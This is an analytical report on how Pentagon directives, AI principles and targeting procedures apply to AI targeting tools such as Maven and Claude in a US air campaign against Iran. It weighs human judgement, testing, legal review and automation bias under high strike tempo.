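If an officer sends a drone to destroy three missile launchers parked beside a particular bridge, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last kilometre, because a person chose the launchers. If the officer instead sends it to patrol a valley and destroy any launcher it finds, it is autonomous. It is still autonomous if the officer watches a live feed and can abort the attack, but the Pentagon then classes it as "operator-supervised".

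An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm of drones sent towards a formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator has still selected those targets. The same hardware can also be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its operators make the final decision on each target, so in practice it is a semi-autonomous weapon.

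The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, or autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", the exclusion most relevant to Maven.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known sentence requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this requirement concerns design, a weapon can meet it even if the officer using it approves everything it proposes. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement.

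Neither the directive nor any other agreed source defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. Some flexibility is reasonable. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to respond, and requiring a person to approve each shot could lead to the loss of the ship. When the target is a building that has stood for 20 years, officers have hours or days to think, so a flexible standard ought to demand much more judgement. But the directive doesn't specify how much more, whether as a number of minutes, a list of checks or a second reviewer, so an officer who spent ten seconds on a target and one who spent an hour could both say that they exercised the appropriate level.

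The phrase may not require a decision about each target. Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) notes that broader human input, on where and how to use a weapon, may be enough. On that reading, an officer who sends a drone into an area has already exercised the required human judgement.

The directive's rules on screens and controls are more specific, and so more useful. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The technology and data sources must also be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". If the directive applied to it, a screen that showed a seven-year-old database entry without its date would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

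### Testing and senior review

Both kinds of weapon must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and test later changes to make sure that an update has not weakened a critical safety feature. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels", which it distinguishes from minimising risk by never attacking.

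Maven's record suggests why the trials need to be realistic. In 2024, according to the Brennan Center, its algorithms reportedly recognised a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather but only 30 per cent in snow. A score from one set of conditions is therefore a poor guide to performance in another. The figures are two years old and concern tanks, so they cannot be used as an error rate for buildings in Iran.

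The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees much of this testing. The Brennan Center reports that the department has cut the office's staff by half. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The testing requirements have not changed, but fewer people are available to check that programmes meet them.

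Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that it attacks only within the time and area its commander intended, and that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target.

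Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might.

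These weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements. Officials are also supposed to document why an exemption applies.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver clause covers the approvals and what the approvers have to verify, but not the general rule on human judgement or the separate section on testing. Legislative text in U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* provides for notice of these waivers, which would make them harder to hide but would not block the weapons.

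The directive permits autonomous weapons but sets conditions and names the officials who must approve them. The Pentagon has not disclosed how often those officials have approved or refused a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional research report that identified no weapon known to have gone through the senior review, and an official who would not discuss individual systems. Later that year, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was also silent about reviews under the new version. The lack of public records could mean that the reviews are classified, or that programmes avoided designs that needed one. The second explanation is plausible because, Lawfare reports, some Pentagon leaders had treated the old review as a bureaucratic barrier.

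### Where Claude and Maven fit

The directive covers only weapon systems, so its application to Maven depends on whether Maven is one. Maven and Claude helped staff find and sort targets, but neither carries an explosive or flies to a target. If Maven is only software that staff use before they order an attack, the directive does not apply to it, though it may apply to a cruise missile fired at a building Maven helped them find.

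Even if Maven does count as part of a weapon system, it would almost certainly be semi-autonomous. The directive's definition of that category expressly allows software to identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise the ones selected, "provided that operator control is retained over the decision to select individual targets". That is close to a description of Maven. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so Maven would not need the three officials' approval.

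The text does not specify how much control an operator must retain, so even an officer who accepts every candidate target at a glance has formally kept control of the selection. If Maven instead sent its own strike orders unless somebody objected within 30 seconds, the software and missile together would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because failing to object does not count as selecting a target. Nothing in the public record suggests that Maven worked this way in Iran.

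### Could tool, operator and missile be one weapon system?

Maven arguably falls under the directive. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system", which the dictionary has long defined broadly as one or more weapons, together with the related equipment, services and personnel they need to be self-sufficient. A missile needs coordinates to find a headquarters, and if a commander's staff routinely get those coordinates through Maven, the software looks like related equipment.

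CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, goes further and proposes a new definition. It argues that the directive's test has always been functional, based on whether something can select and engage targets, and that software commanding drones can do this as well as the drones can. It would therefore treat the software that links sensors, targets and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The paper calls for the United States to build this software faster, citing Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, as a model; restraint is not its main purpose.

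The directive lists identifying, cueing and prioritising targets among the "engagement-related functions" of a semi-autonomous weapon. A program that points to a particular building performs one of those functions, unlike a program that forecasts rain. This distinction suggests an answer to the main objection, which is that the argument has no obvious stopping point and could extend weapons testing to everything a strike depends on, including weather forecasts, maps, fuel records and email.

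This makes the one-system view a better account of how a strike happens, though it achieves less than its supporters might expect. The CSIS proposal would still define an autonomous weapon as one that can engage "without further intervention by a human operator", so software that waits for an officer's order would probably fall outside the definition. Under the existing text, the one-system view would make Maven part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which would not require senior review. But Maven would become subject to lesser-known requirements for realistic testing, new tests after changes, legal review, and data sources that staff can audit. These are the requirements most likely to catch an old database entry. The argument over whether Maven is "autonomous" therefore distracts from the more useful question of whether it is part of a weapon.

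Just Security reached a related conclusion in July, while the update was pending. AI in the Iran war was already automating or advising on steps before and after anyone aimed a weapon, which a policy focused on the weapon itself may not adequately cover. The Pentagon could resolve this by adding a short section on targeting software to the overdue revision, without redefining autonomy.

### "Always been in the loop"

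The Pentagon official who replied to Lyngaas cited the 2023 directive to support the claim that a human has "always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. A month later, the department gave the same sentence to the Washington news outlet NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human "in the loop" for every attack. Specialists generally say that a person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs that person's decision before it attacks, and "on the loop" if the person supervises and can step in. The first phrase roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. But the directive also has a procedure for approving weapons that attack without any further decision by an operator, and it exempts some defensive ones from that procedure.

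The official may have been describing past practice rather than the text. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no direct Pentagon denial. Even so, "always" is too strong if it includes defensive weapons that select and fire at incoming missiles under supervision. The sentence could also mean only that a person decided to switch the weapon on. That is very likely true, but it is equally true of the drone that patrols the valley and chooses which launchers to attack.

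The official also told NOTUS that the military's policies ensure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is closer to a claim about Maven, and it may well be accurate for the final order to strike. The official did not say whether putting a building on the target list is also a "critical" decision.

"In the loop" means that a person will be there, while "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vaguer but concerns what that person is able to do. A tired officer who approves every suggestion satisfies the promise to CNN, but a critic could argue that a system designed to produce that behaviour fails the directive. By replacing the directive's standard with a simpler one, the Pentagon's spokespeople have made its policy on autonomous weapons sound stricter than it is, and have dropped the part that would be most relevant to Maven.

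### Legal review of weapons and software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" is lawful before they use it. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policies. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a military service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. If the system needs senior approval, lawyers must finish a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

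These reviews assess the weapon in general. The lawyers consider whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a particular military objective. The reviews do not approve individual strikes; a judge advocate advises the commander on those. A missile can pass its review and still hit a school because someone gave it the wrong coordinates.

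The legal review of a weapon covers the software inside it. The directive also requires a review when the Pentagon buys or modifies Maven if Maven is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but not if it is a separate intelligence tool. Critics would have a stronger argument under Article 36, which covers a "means or method of warfare", because a way of producing targets at great speed is arguably a method of warfare. However, the article does not bind the United States as a treaty.

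Updates are harder, because the directive uses three different thresholds:

| What changes | What follows under the directive |
|---|---|
| A "modification" of the weapon system | Legal review |
| "Any further changes" after initial operational testing | Appropriate new testing |
| Algorithms, missions, targets, setting or enemy countermeasures that "substantially differ" from those already approved | New senior review, for autonomous weapons that need one |

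If engineers retrain a drone's image-recognition model to find a second type of missile launcher, testers should check it again and lawyers probably should too. A new senior review would depend on whether the wider set of targets takes the drone outside its original approval. If the engineers only fix a fault in the display, the drone still needs testing, but it would be hard to call the repair a modification that requires legal review. The directive does not define how large a modification must be to require one. This gap was manageable when a weapon changed every few years, but it is less so when a supplier may issue a new model every few months.

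When the Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok, it made a much larger change than a routine update. If Maven were part of a weapon system, it would be hard to argue that the switch was not a modification. Since the Pentagon can treat Maven as a separate tool, the directive did not require a legal review of Claude or of the models that replaced it. It is not publicly known whether lawyers reviewed either version anyway.

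A traditional review might not have achieved much. Lawyers could quickly approve a program that summarises documents, because it is not inherently indiscriminate and no treaty bans it. They would learn more by asking which tasks the model had passed tests for, how often it had misidentified buildings, and whether the officer could trace its answer to a dated source. Those are closer to engineering questions, which is an argument for lawyers and testers reviewing such programs together.

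### The 2020 AI principles

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI cover Maven whether or not it is a weapon. The defense secretary adopted the five principles on 21 February 2020, and Directive 3000.09 later repeated them in full. They say AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and take steps to reduce unintended bias. Relevant personnel should understand the technology and be able to audit its data sources. Each capability needs "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within them, and people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

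Two of these would help in the last section's example of the compound. Traceability should let an officer trace the label "headquarters" back to the seven-year-old entry behind it. Reliability should mean that somebody had tested the language model specifically on identifying military sites. The reliability requirement is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, whose commercial appeal is that people can use it for tasks nobody defined beforehand. The Pentagon's public account of Claude's work left some tasks unnamed and would be far too vague to base a test on.

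The principles remain part of Pentagon policy, and no public order has withdrawn them, but the department has not finished carrying them out. Its 2022 plan for doing so, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, set out 64 efforts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its findings on the plan on 14 October 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. The office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, the month the war began. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other tasks, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

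Officials also acknowledged that weapons and projects with AI do not always adhere closely to the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). None of this proves that Maven broke the principles. A program can be well run even if the department's plan is unfinished, and Maven has more money and attention than most. But a Pentagon official who cites the principles as a safeguard is relying partly on procedures that the department had not finished when the bombing started.

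### The 2024 memorandum and its banned uses

Until June 2026, a White House framework set much more concrete limits. It accompanied NSM-25, the national security memorandum on AI that President Biden issued in October 2024, and listed uses of AI that national security agencies could not adopt. These included tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, and removing human control from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

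One ban dealt directly with air strikes. Agencies could not use AI before an attack to estimate civilian casualties or detect whether civilians were present unless they had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw the estimates. The ban applied to a specific step in choosing a target, whether or not the software counted as a weapon, and Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent rule.

For other high-risk uses, the framework required safeguards such as testing and monitoring. The Brennan Center criticised agencies' broad power to waive these safeguards, including where they would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency at war could argue this about almost any delay. The waiver applied only to the safeguards, not to the separate list of banned uses.

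Trump's memorandum of 5 June "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 document "and associated guidance", which naturally includes the framework. The earlier rules were therefore in force throughout the first campaign of the Iran war, from the opening strikes on 28 February to the ceasefire of 8 April, but not when fighting resumed in July. If the Pentagon used software to estimate civilian casualties in March, it had to comply with a White House rule, and anyone investigating a March strike should ask for the test results. By July that rule no longer existed, although the law on precautions and proportionality had not changed.

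The replacement forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, makes commanders accountable, and orders new testing methods. Its public text has no counterpart to the old rule on casualty estimates and no list of banned military uses. It orders a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex, both due within 90 days. The annex could contain the missing limits, but the public and most people who work on AI policy could not read it.

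Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration of "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating Directive 3000.09 under Biden, was less worried about the coming revision, telling NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His point is fair for a missile that might turn on its own side, since commanders suffer the consequences immediately, but it is less reassuring for a tool that is fast, popular with its users and occasionally wrong about who is inside a building.

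### The January 2026 AI strategy

The Pentagon began to change direction before the war. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum that called for an "AI-first" fighting force and required contracts to allow the department "any lawful use" of AI models. According to Arms Control Today, the memorandum implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

The strategy's treatment of testing is its most important part for Maven. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* reports that Hegseth's memorandum classed several kinds of oversight as "blockers", including testing and evaluation, contracting procedures, and authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software normally needs before it runs on a military network). A new Barrier Removal Board can waive them. The commentary argues that this turns governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception".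 It also finds that the strategy redefined responsible AI, moving away from the department's earlier approach of checking a system throughout its life.

Hegseth's position has some merit, because slow approvals can leave troops using a worse tool, which can also kill civilians. The unconnected systems that Maven replaced did not guarantee accuracy. Some approvals are repetitive, and a board that removes duplicates could be useful. But testing is different from duplicate paperwork, because without it nobody knows whether a system is good. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made much the same point to Oliverio: "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI."

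As part of the department, the board can waive only the department's own procedures. Directive 3000.09 has its own waiver route through the deputy secretary, and its testing rules apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway". A weapons programme could therefore argue with some force that the board's waivers do not apply to it. As long as Maven, the tool that handles the most targets, remains outside the directive, it has no such protection from a decision to skip a test and depends most on the rules that are easiest to waive.

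### Who can enforce these policies?

By early December 2026 the four policies stood as follows, alongside the presidential memorandum that replaced one of them:

| Policy | Still in force? | Whom it binds | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, with an update overdue | Everyone in the Pentagon who develops, buys or uses the weapons it covers | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review; department leaders can rewrite the rest |
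| AI principles (2020) | Yes | Pentagon staff who develop or use AI | No waiver in the text; a defense secretary can withdraw them |
| National security memorandum (2024) | No; Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 | Formerly, national security agencies | Agencies could waive many safeguards; a president could end it |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | Yes | Pentagon components | The defense secretary |
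| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Yes | National security agencies | The president |

People outside the government cannot directly enforce any of these documents. Trump's memorandum states that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States", a standard clause in such documents. Directive 3000.09 and the AI principles are instructions to the department's own staff and give outsiders no procedure for complaints. An Iranian family could not win a case in an American court by showing that Maven's designers had ignored the principle of traceability. Anthropic also could not have used the directive to make the Pentagon test Claude.

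Superiors within the department can discipline staff or stop a programme that breaks the rules, but they can also change the rules and are under orders to speed up. The GAO can examine records and publish its findings. It recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortages in its responsible AI office and give the idle council a formal charter, but it cannot compel the department to do either.

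Congress has stronger powers, including withholding money, demanding reports and turning a policy into a statute that the Pentagon could not repeal. Senators have proposed writing parts of Directive 3000.09 into law. Horowitz thinks Congress could make a difference by legislating on the human role in using force. Without legislation, members mostly have to ask the department for information. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the department was considering for the new directive, and had received no answer when NOTUS published its story.

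## How targets are checked, and what speed does to the checks

CENTCOM's staff already have a procedure for checking targets, and it is older than Maven. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, set out the standard version in two instructions, one on building a file for each target and the other on protecting civilian sites. The public versions date from 2016 and 2015 respectively. Later editions may differ, and each command can add its own rules, so CENTCOM's procedure may have been different by the time it attacked Iran.

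### Nomination, vetting and validation

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), any command, military service or supporting agency can nominate a target. Analysts build an electronic folder with the site's name, coordinates and function, its importance to the enemy, and the sources for this information. The command must have the folder reviewed independently before the site counts as a "candidate target".

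The next step is target vetting, which checks that the intelligence is accurate and current. The command sends the folder to the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Each votes on whether its own intelligence supports the description of the target, but not on whether an attack would be wise or lawful. An agency that disagrees with the description must give its reasons, and one with no relevant intelligence or expertise is supposed to abstain.

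The routine timetable allows ten working days for a batch of about 20 candidates. A commander can ask for answers within 48 hours or sooner, but has to justify the request with more than the words "operational necessity". A commander may also skip vetting altogether, although the standards advise against this and warn that it may significantly increase the commander's operational risk.

Validation is harder to avoid. A candidate becomes a target only when an authorised officer approves it. Before that, a legal adviser, usually a judge advocate, advises on whether it is lawful and recommends what restrictions should apply. Staff validate each target once for planning and again for attack, because conditions around a site can change in between. Commanders can shorten this process too, but someone with the right authority still has to put the target on the list.

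The standards also contain a remedy for outdated intelligence, such as the seven-year-old database entry in the walled compound example. Each folder must show when analysts first produced and last updated it. Each command must also set its own limit on the age of the intelligence behind its targets. A target whose intelligence is older than the limit comes off the list and should pass vetting and validation again before it returns. A one-year limit would have removed the compound long ago, but CENTCOM's limit is not public.

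Other provisions are less protective. Staff should vet a listed target again only if they have observed significant changes, so a change nobody has noticed would not prompt a new review. Target images need a routine check only every five years, although in a crisis staff must recheck the relevant ones "as quickly as possible before operations commence". One planning assumption for sharing this work among agencies is that routine intelligence production "may be suspended or delayed" in a crisis, when commanders most need up-to-date descriptions. When the standards became public, Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, picked out a warning printed in bold that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

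### The no-strike list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) covers the places that US forces must not attack. It lists schools, hospitals, places of worship and refugee camps in the more sensitive of two categories, and houses, markets and most public utilities in the other. Staff must check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack.

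Under the 2015 rules, one outdated record could make this check fail, as in the compound example, because the no-strike list is in the same Defense Intelligence Agency database as the target lists. Staff can write a first draft of the no-strike list by searching the database for category codes, such as the code for a civilian school. The search will miss a school if an analyst once coded the building as a barracks and nobody has changed the code.

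New protected sites are added to the list only if somebody reports them. A command can add an unverified site immediately, and the instruction calls this prudent when the site is at risk. Without a target list or designated area to guide their search, staff start with the national capital and end with towns of under 20,000 people.

The regional commander or a delegate must decide to take a protected building off the list, with the date and reason recorded. Staff can skip this step if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the building and the strike is urgent, or if troops are under fire from it. Once a former school or clinic has gone 12 months without a sign of returning to civilian use, staff should work to delete its civilian record from the database. Analysts are supposed to keep reviewing the deleted entry, but the officer looking at the target list would lose a reminder of what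 the building used to be.

The instruction is stricter about civilian sites inside military bases. Staff must give a clinic inside a base its own entry and assume it is still a clinic unless they have confirmed otherwise. In the compound example, this rule would protect the clinic inside the north wall, provided someone had recorded it.

### Estimating civilian harm

Analysts use collateral damage estimation to assess what else the weapon might hit. They ask whether they have positively identified the target, whether protected people or places lie within range of the weapon's effects, and whether a different weapon or method would spare them. If those people or places would still be at risk, analysts estimate casualties and ask whether the harm would be excessive and whether a more senior commander should decide. The analysis has five levels of increasing detail, and only the fifth produces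 a casualty estimate.

Commands should use images less than 90 days old for this work. A commander can extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in nearby civilian sites. According to a footnote, the limit does not set a timetable for updating the intelligence database. The description of a target may therefore be older than the images of the civilian sites around it, up to whatever cut-off the command has set.

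The estimate also depends on that description being right. Analysts count civilians around the target, and inside it if the building has both military and civilian uses. If the database describes a working clinic as purely military, analysts may not count its patients.

The 2015 instruction used a threshold called the noncombatant casualty cut-off value. A target was "sensitive" if estimated casualties exceeded the threshold, and some sensitive targets needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon removed the threshold from its doctrine in 2018. The department maintained that its estimation process was rigorous without it, but Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that with such a number, people have to discuss how much harm is acceptable. Both had a point, since a fixed number can start to look like an allowance, but junior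 officers can also use it to judge when to stop and consult someone.

The instruction warns commanders not to treat the estimates as "ground truth", but also says the method should not be the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. An unfinished estimate therefore does not automatically stop a strike, which is sensible if a missile launcher is about to move but less reassuring if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow.

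### What a commander can shorten

| Step | Is it mandatory? | What a commander can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | No, but strongly recommended | Ten working days can become 48 hours or less, or the commander can skip it |
| Age limit on intelligence | Yes | The command chooses the limit |
| Legal adviser's recommendation | Yes, before a target joins the list | No minimum time |
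| Approval by an authorised officer | Yes | The commander can delegate it and compress the process |
| Check against the no-strike list | Yes | Staff need not amend the list first in urgent cases or under fire |
| Collateral damage estimate | Yes, subject to the right of self-defence | Analysts can work faster, or use images up to 180 days old |

This procedure is firmest in requiring approvals and weakest in checking the facts behind them. A commander can truthfully say that a lawyer gave advice and an authorised officer approved the target, even if no outside agency confirmed what the building was. Hegseth's statement that "humans make decisions" describes the part of the process that the rules already guarantee.

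### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The vetting agencies mostly examine what the enemy is doing at a site. To learn more about the civilians nearby, the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in 2022, after criticism of earlier US strikes. By the end of 2024 it had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Center for Civilians in Conflict research published by Just Security. Many had joined planning teams and the targeting process. The Intercept (2026) reported that the plan's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence once had 40 civilian staff and gave basic training to 212 people from CENTCOM and other organisations.

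The Pentagon began to dismantle this system in 2025, and in May of that year it asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, issued an evaluation of the plan on 13 May 2026, while the April ceasefire with Iran was holding. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) summarises the watchdog's findings: meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved to other jobs, and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. The watchdog concluded that the department might not be complying with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. It also found that the cuts were increasing risks to military missions, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

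The military had also stopped funding a database of civilian harm. According to The Intercept, the commander overseeing the Iran war said the same week that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database could have helped to corroborate them. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called even the watchdog's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

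Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, did not believe him. Reorganisation does not explain why the department asked Congress to abolish the legal requirement for the centre, though it may explain some of the missing staff. The Intercept reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in July that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties.

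The centre's staff were among the few people whose main job was to ask about harm to civilians, and the department had sidelined them before its largest air campaign in decades. The vetting agencies and the no-strike list still existed, and there is no evidence here that any strike in Iran went wrong because an adviser had left.

### Lawyers and "stupid rules of engagement"

Hegseth also removed the services' most senior judge advocates in February 2025, telling Fox News that he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks. These officers led the military's legal branches and did not sit in CENTCOM's daily targeting meetings, so dismissing them did not take a lawyer away from any strike. The dismissals more likely affected the lawyers who stayed, since a major who thinks a target needs another day's work may find it harder to say so after seeing the profession's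 top generals lose their jobs. It is not known whether the dismissals changed any advice on Iran.

Hegseth has also scorned what he calls "stupid rules of engagement" and called for "maximum lethality", the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when and how they may use force. They are often stricter than the law of armed conflict, so a defense secretary can relax them without breaking the law. But relaxing them can remove a margin for error. If the rules forbid a strike near a school without a general's approval, an officer who misjudges the law still has to stop and ask. Without that rule, the officer could go ahead with an unlawful strike by mistake.

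The Pentagon is putting AI into this process to gain speed. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Hegseth told senators in April, listing "targeting cycles" among the uses of AI, according to Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, said in a CNN report that ABC17 News carried that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders have to observe, decide and act. He said the side that does so fastest has an advantage.

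The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports a general's claim that AI cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Fast, imperfect software is much easier to justify for these warnings than for choosing targets, because a crew loses little by turning away from a missile battery that isn't there. If the software identifies a building as a headquarters after a clinic has replaced it, a crew may bomb the building and kill everyone inside.

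### Could software replace the lawyer?

Press accounts of the war said the targeting software assessed the legal grounds for a strike. A headline in The Intercept linked the cuts in civilian protection staff to the arrival of "AI Assessments". Neither description makes clear what the software examines. It might only confirm that somebody has checked the no-strike list, compare the target's category with the rules of engagement, or use a language model to write a paragraph explaining why the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

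Using a program to check for missing steps would be useful, because it will not overlook a blank field as a tired lawyer might. The written explanation is riskier, because a language model can produce a fluent legal argument from a seven-year-old database entry as easily as from yesterday's images, and the lawyer reading it may see no sign that anything is wrong. If the model takes its facts from the same database as the target list, its assessment also adds no independent evidence about the building.

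The Joint Chiefs of Staff standards require a recommendation from a legal adviser. A program could help prepare it, but the program's output alone would not meet the standards. Federal law also forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with judge advocates' ability to give commanders independent legal advice. Often the most useful thing a judge advocate can do is ask about something missing from the file, such as when anyone last looked at the site. Someone then has to find out, and the lawyer has to be willing to advise against the strike until they do.

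A tool's answer is not legal advice. Defenders of automation could fairly reply that a lawyer with a minute for each target will not ask many questions either, but that is a reason to give the lawyer a better tool and more time.

### Eighty-six seconds

CENTCOM has not published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took, so these calculations are only illustrative. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. A single commander approving every target in person would have 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. At the campaign's average rate, the teams would have about 84 minutes per target and the commander about four.

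The checks were probably less rushed than the first-day figure suggests. Many of the first thousand targets were presumably fixed sites that planners had known about for years, and staff could have checked them long before the war. Targets that analysts found during the campaign are a greater worry. If the intelligence agencies had vetted all 13,000 targets during those 38 days in standard batches of 20, they would have needed 650 sessions, or about 17 a day.

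Some checks would still have needed few staff. Spending two minutes checking the date of each entry would have taken about 430 hours for 13,000 targets, which two analysts could have done in 38 days by working on it six hours a day each. Spending half an hour on fresh images of each target would have taken 6,500 hours, or about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day over the same period. That is roughly the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' entire targeting cell when it used Maven in exercises. If a command had to double its cell to check the results properly, the software would save fewer staff, though 40 people would still be far fewer than the 2,000 in the Iraq cell of 2003.

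Even a low error rate matters with 13,000 targets. The next table shows how many entries would be out of date at different assumed rates. The real rate is not public.

| Share of entries out of date | Number among 13,000 | Left if reviewers catch half | Left if reviewers catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 | 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 1% | 130 | 65 | 13 |
| 5% | 650 | 325 | 65 |

Some of those errors would be harmless, such as a strike on an empty depot, but others could hit a clinic or a block of flats. The total rises with the number of strikes even if nobody becomes less careful. At the same 1 per cent rate, a campaign of 1,300 targets would include 13 outdated entries instead of 130. A command that strikes ten times as many targets therefore has to check each one more accurately to keep the number of mistakes the same.

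Admiral Cooper has said that AI cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute. That could improve the checks, because analysts who spend less time collecting data have more time to question it. But their commander decides whether they use that time to question the data or to work on more targets.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

At 29 minutes per target, a reviewer would check about 17 targets in an eight-hour shift. If 1 per cent of the entries were out of date, the reviewer would see an outdated one about once every six shifts. After seeing about a hundred entries that were fine, it would be natural for the reviewer to trust the next one.

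That misplaced trust is the automation bias that Human Rights Watch warned about. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) discusses it alongside the related problems of confirmation bias and de-skilling. Confirmation bias leads people to favour evidence for what they already believe, so an officer who reads "missile headquarters" may see an ordinary lorry as a military one. De-skilling is the loss of ability that comes from leaving a task to a machine. An analyst who rarely examines raw images may become less able to spot the software's errors.

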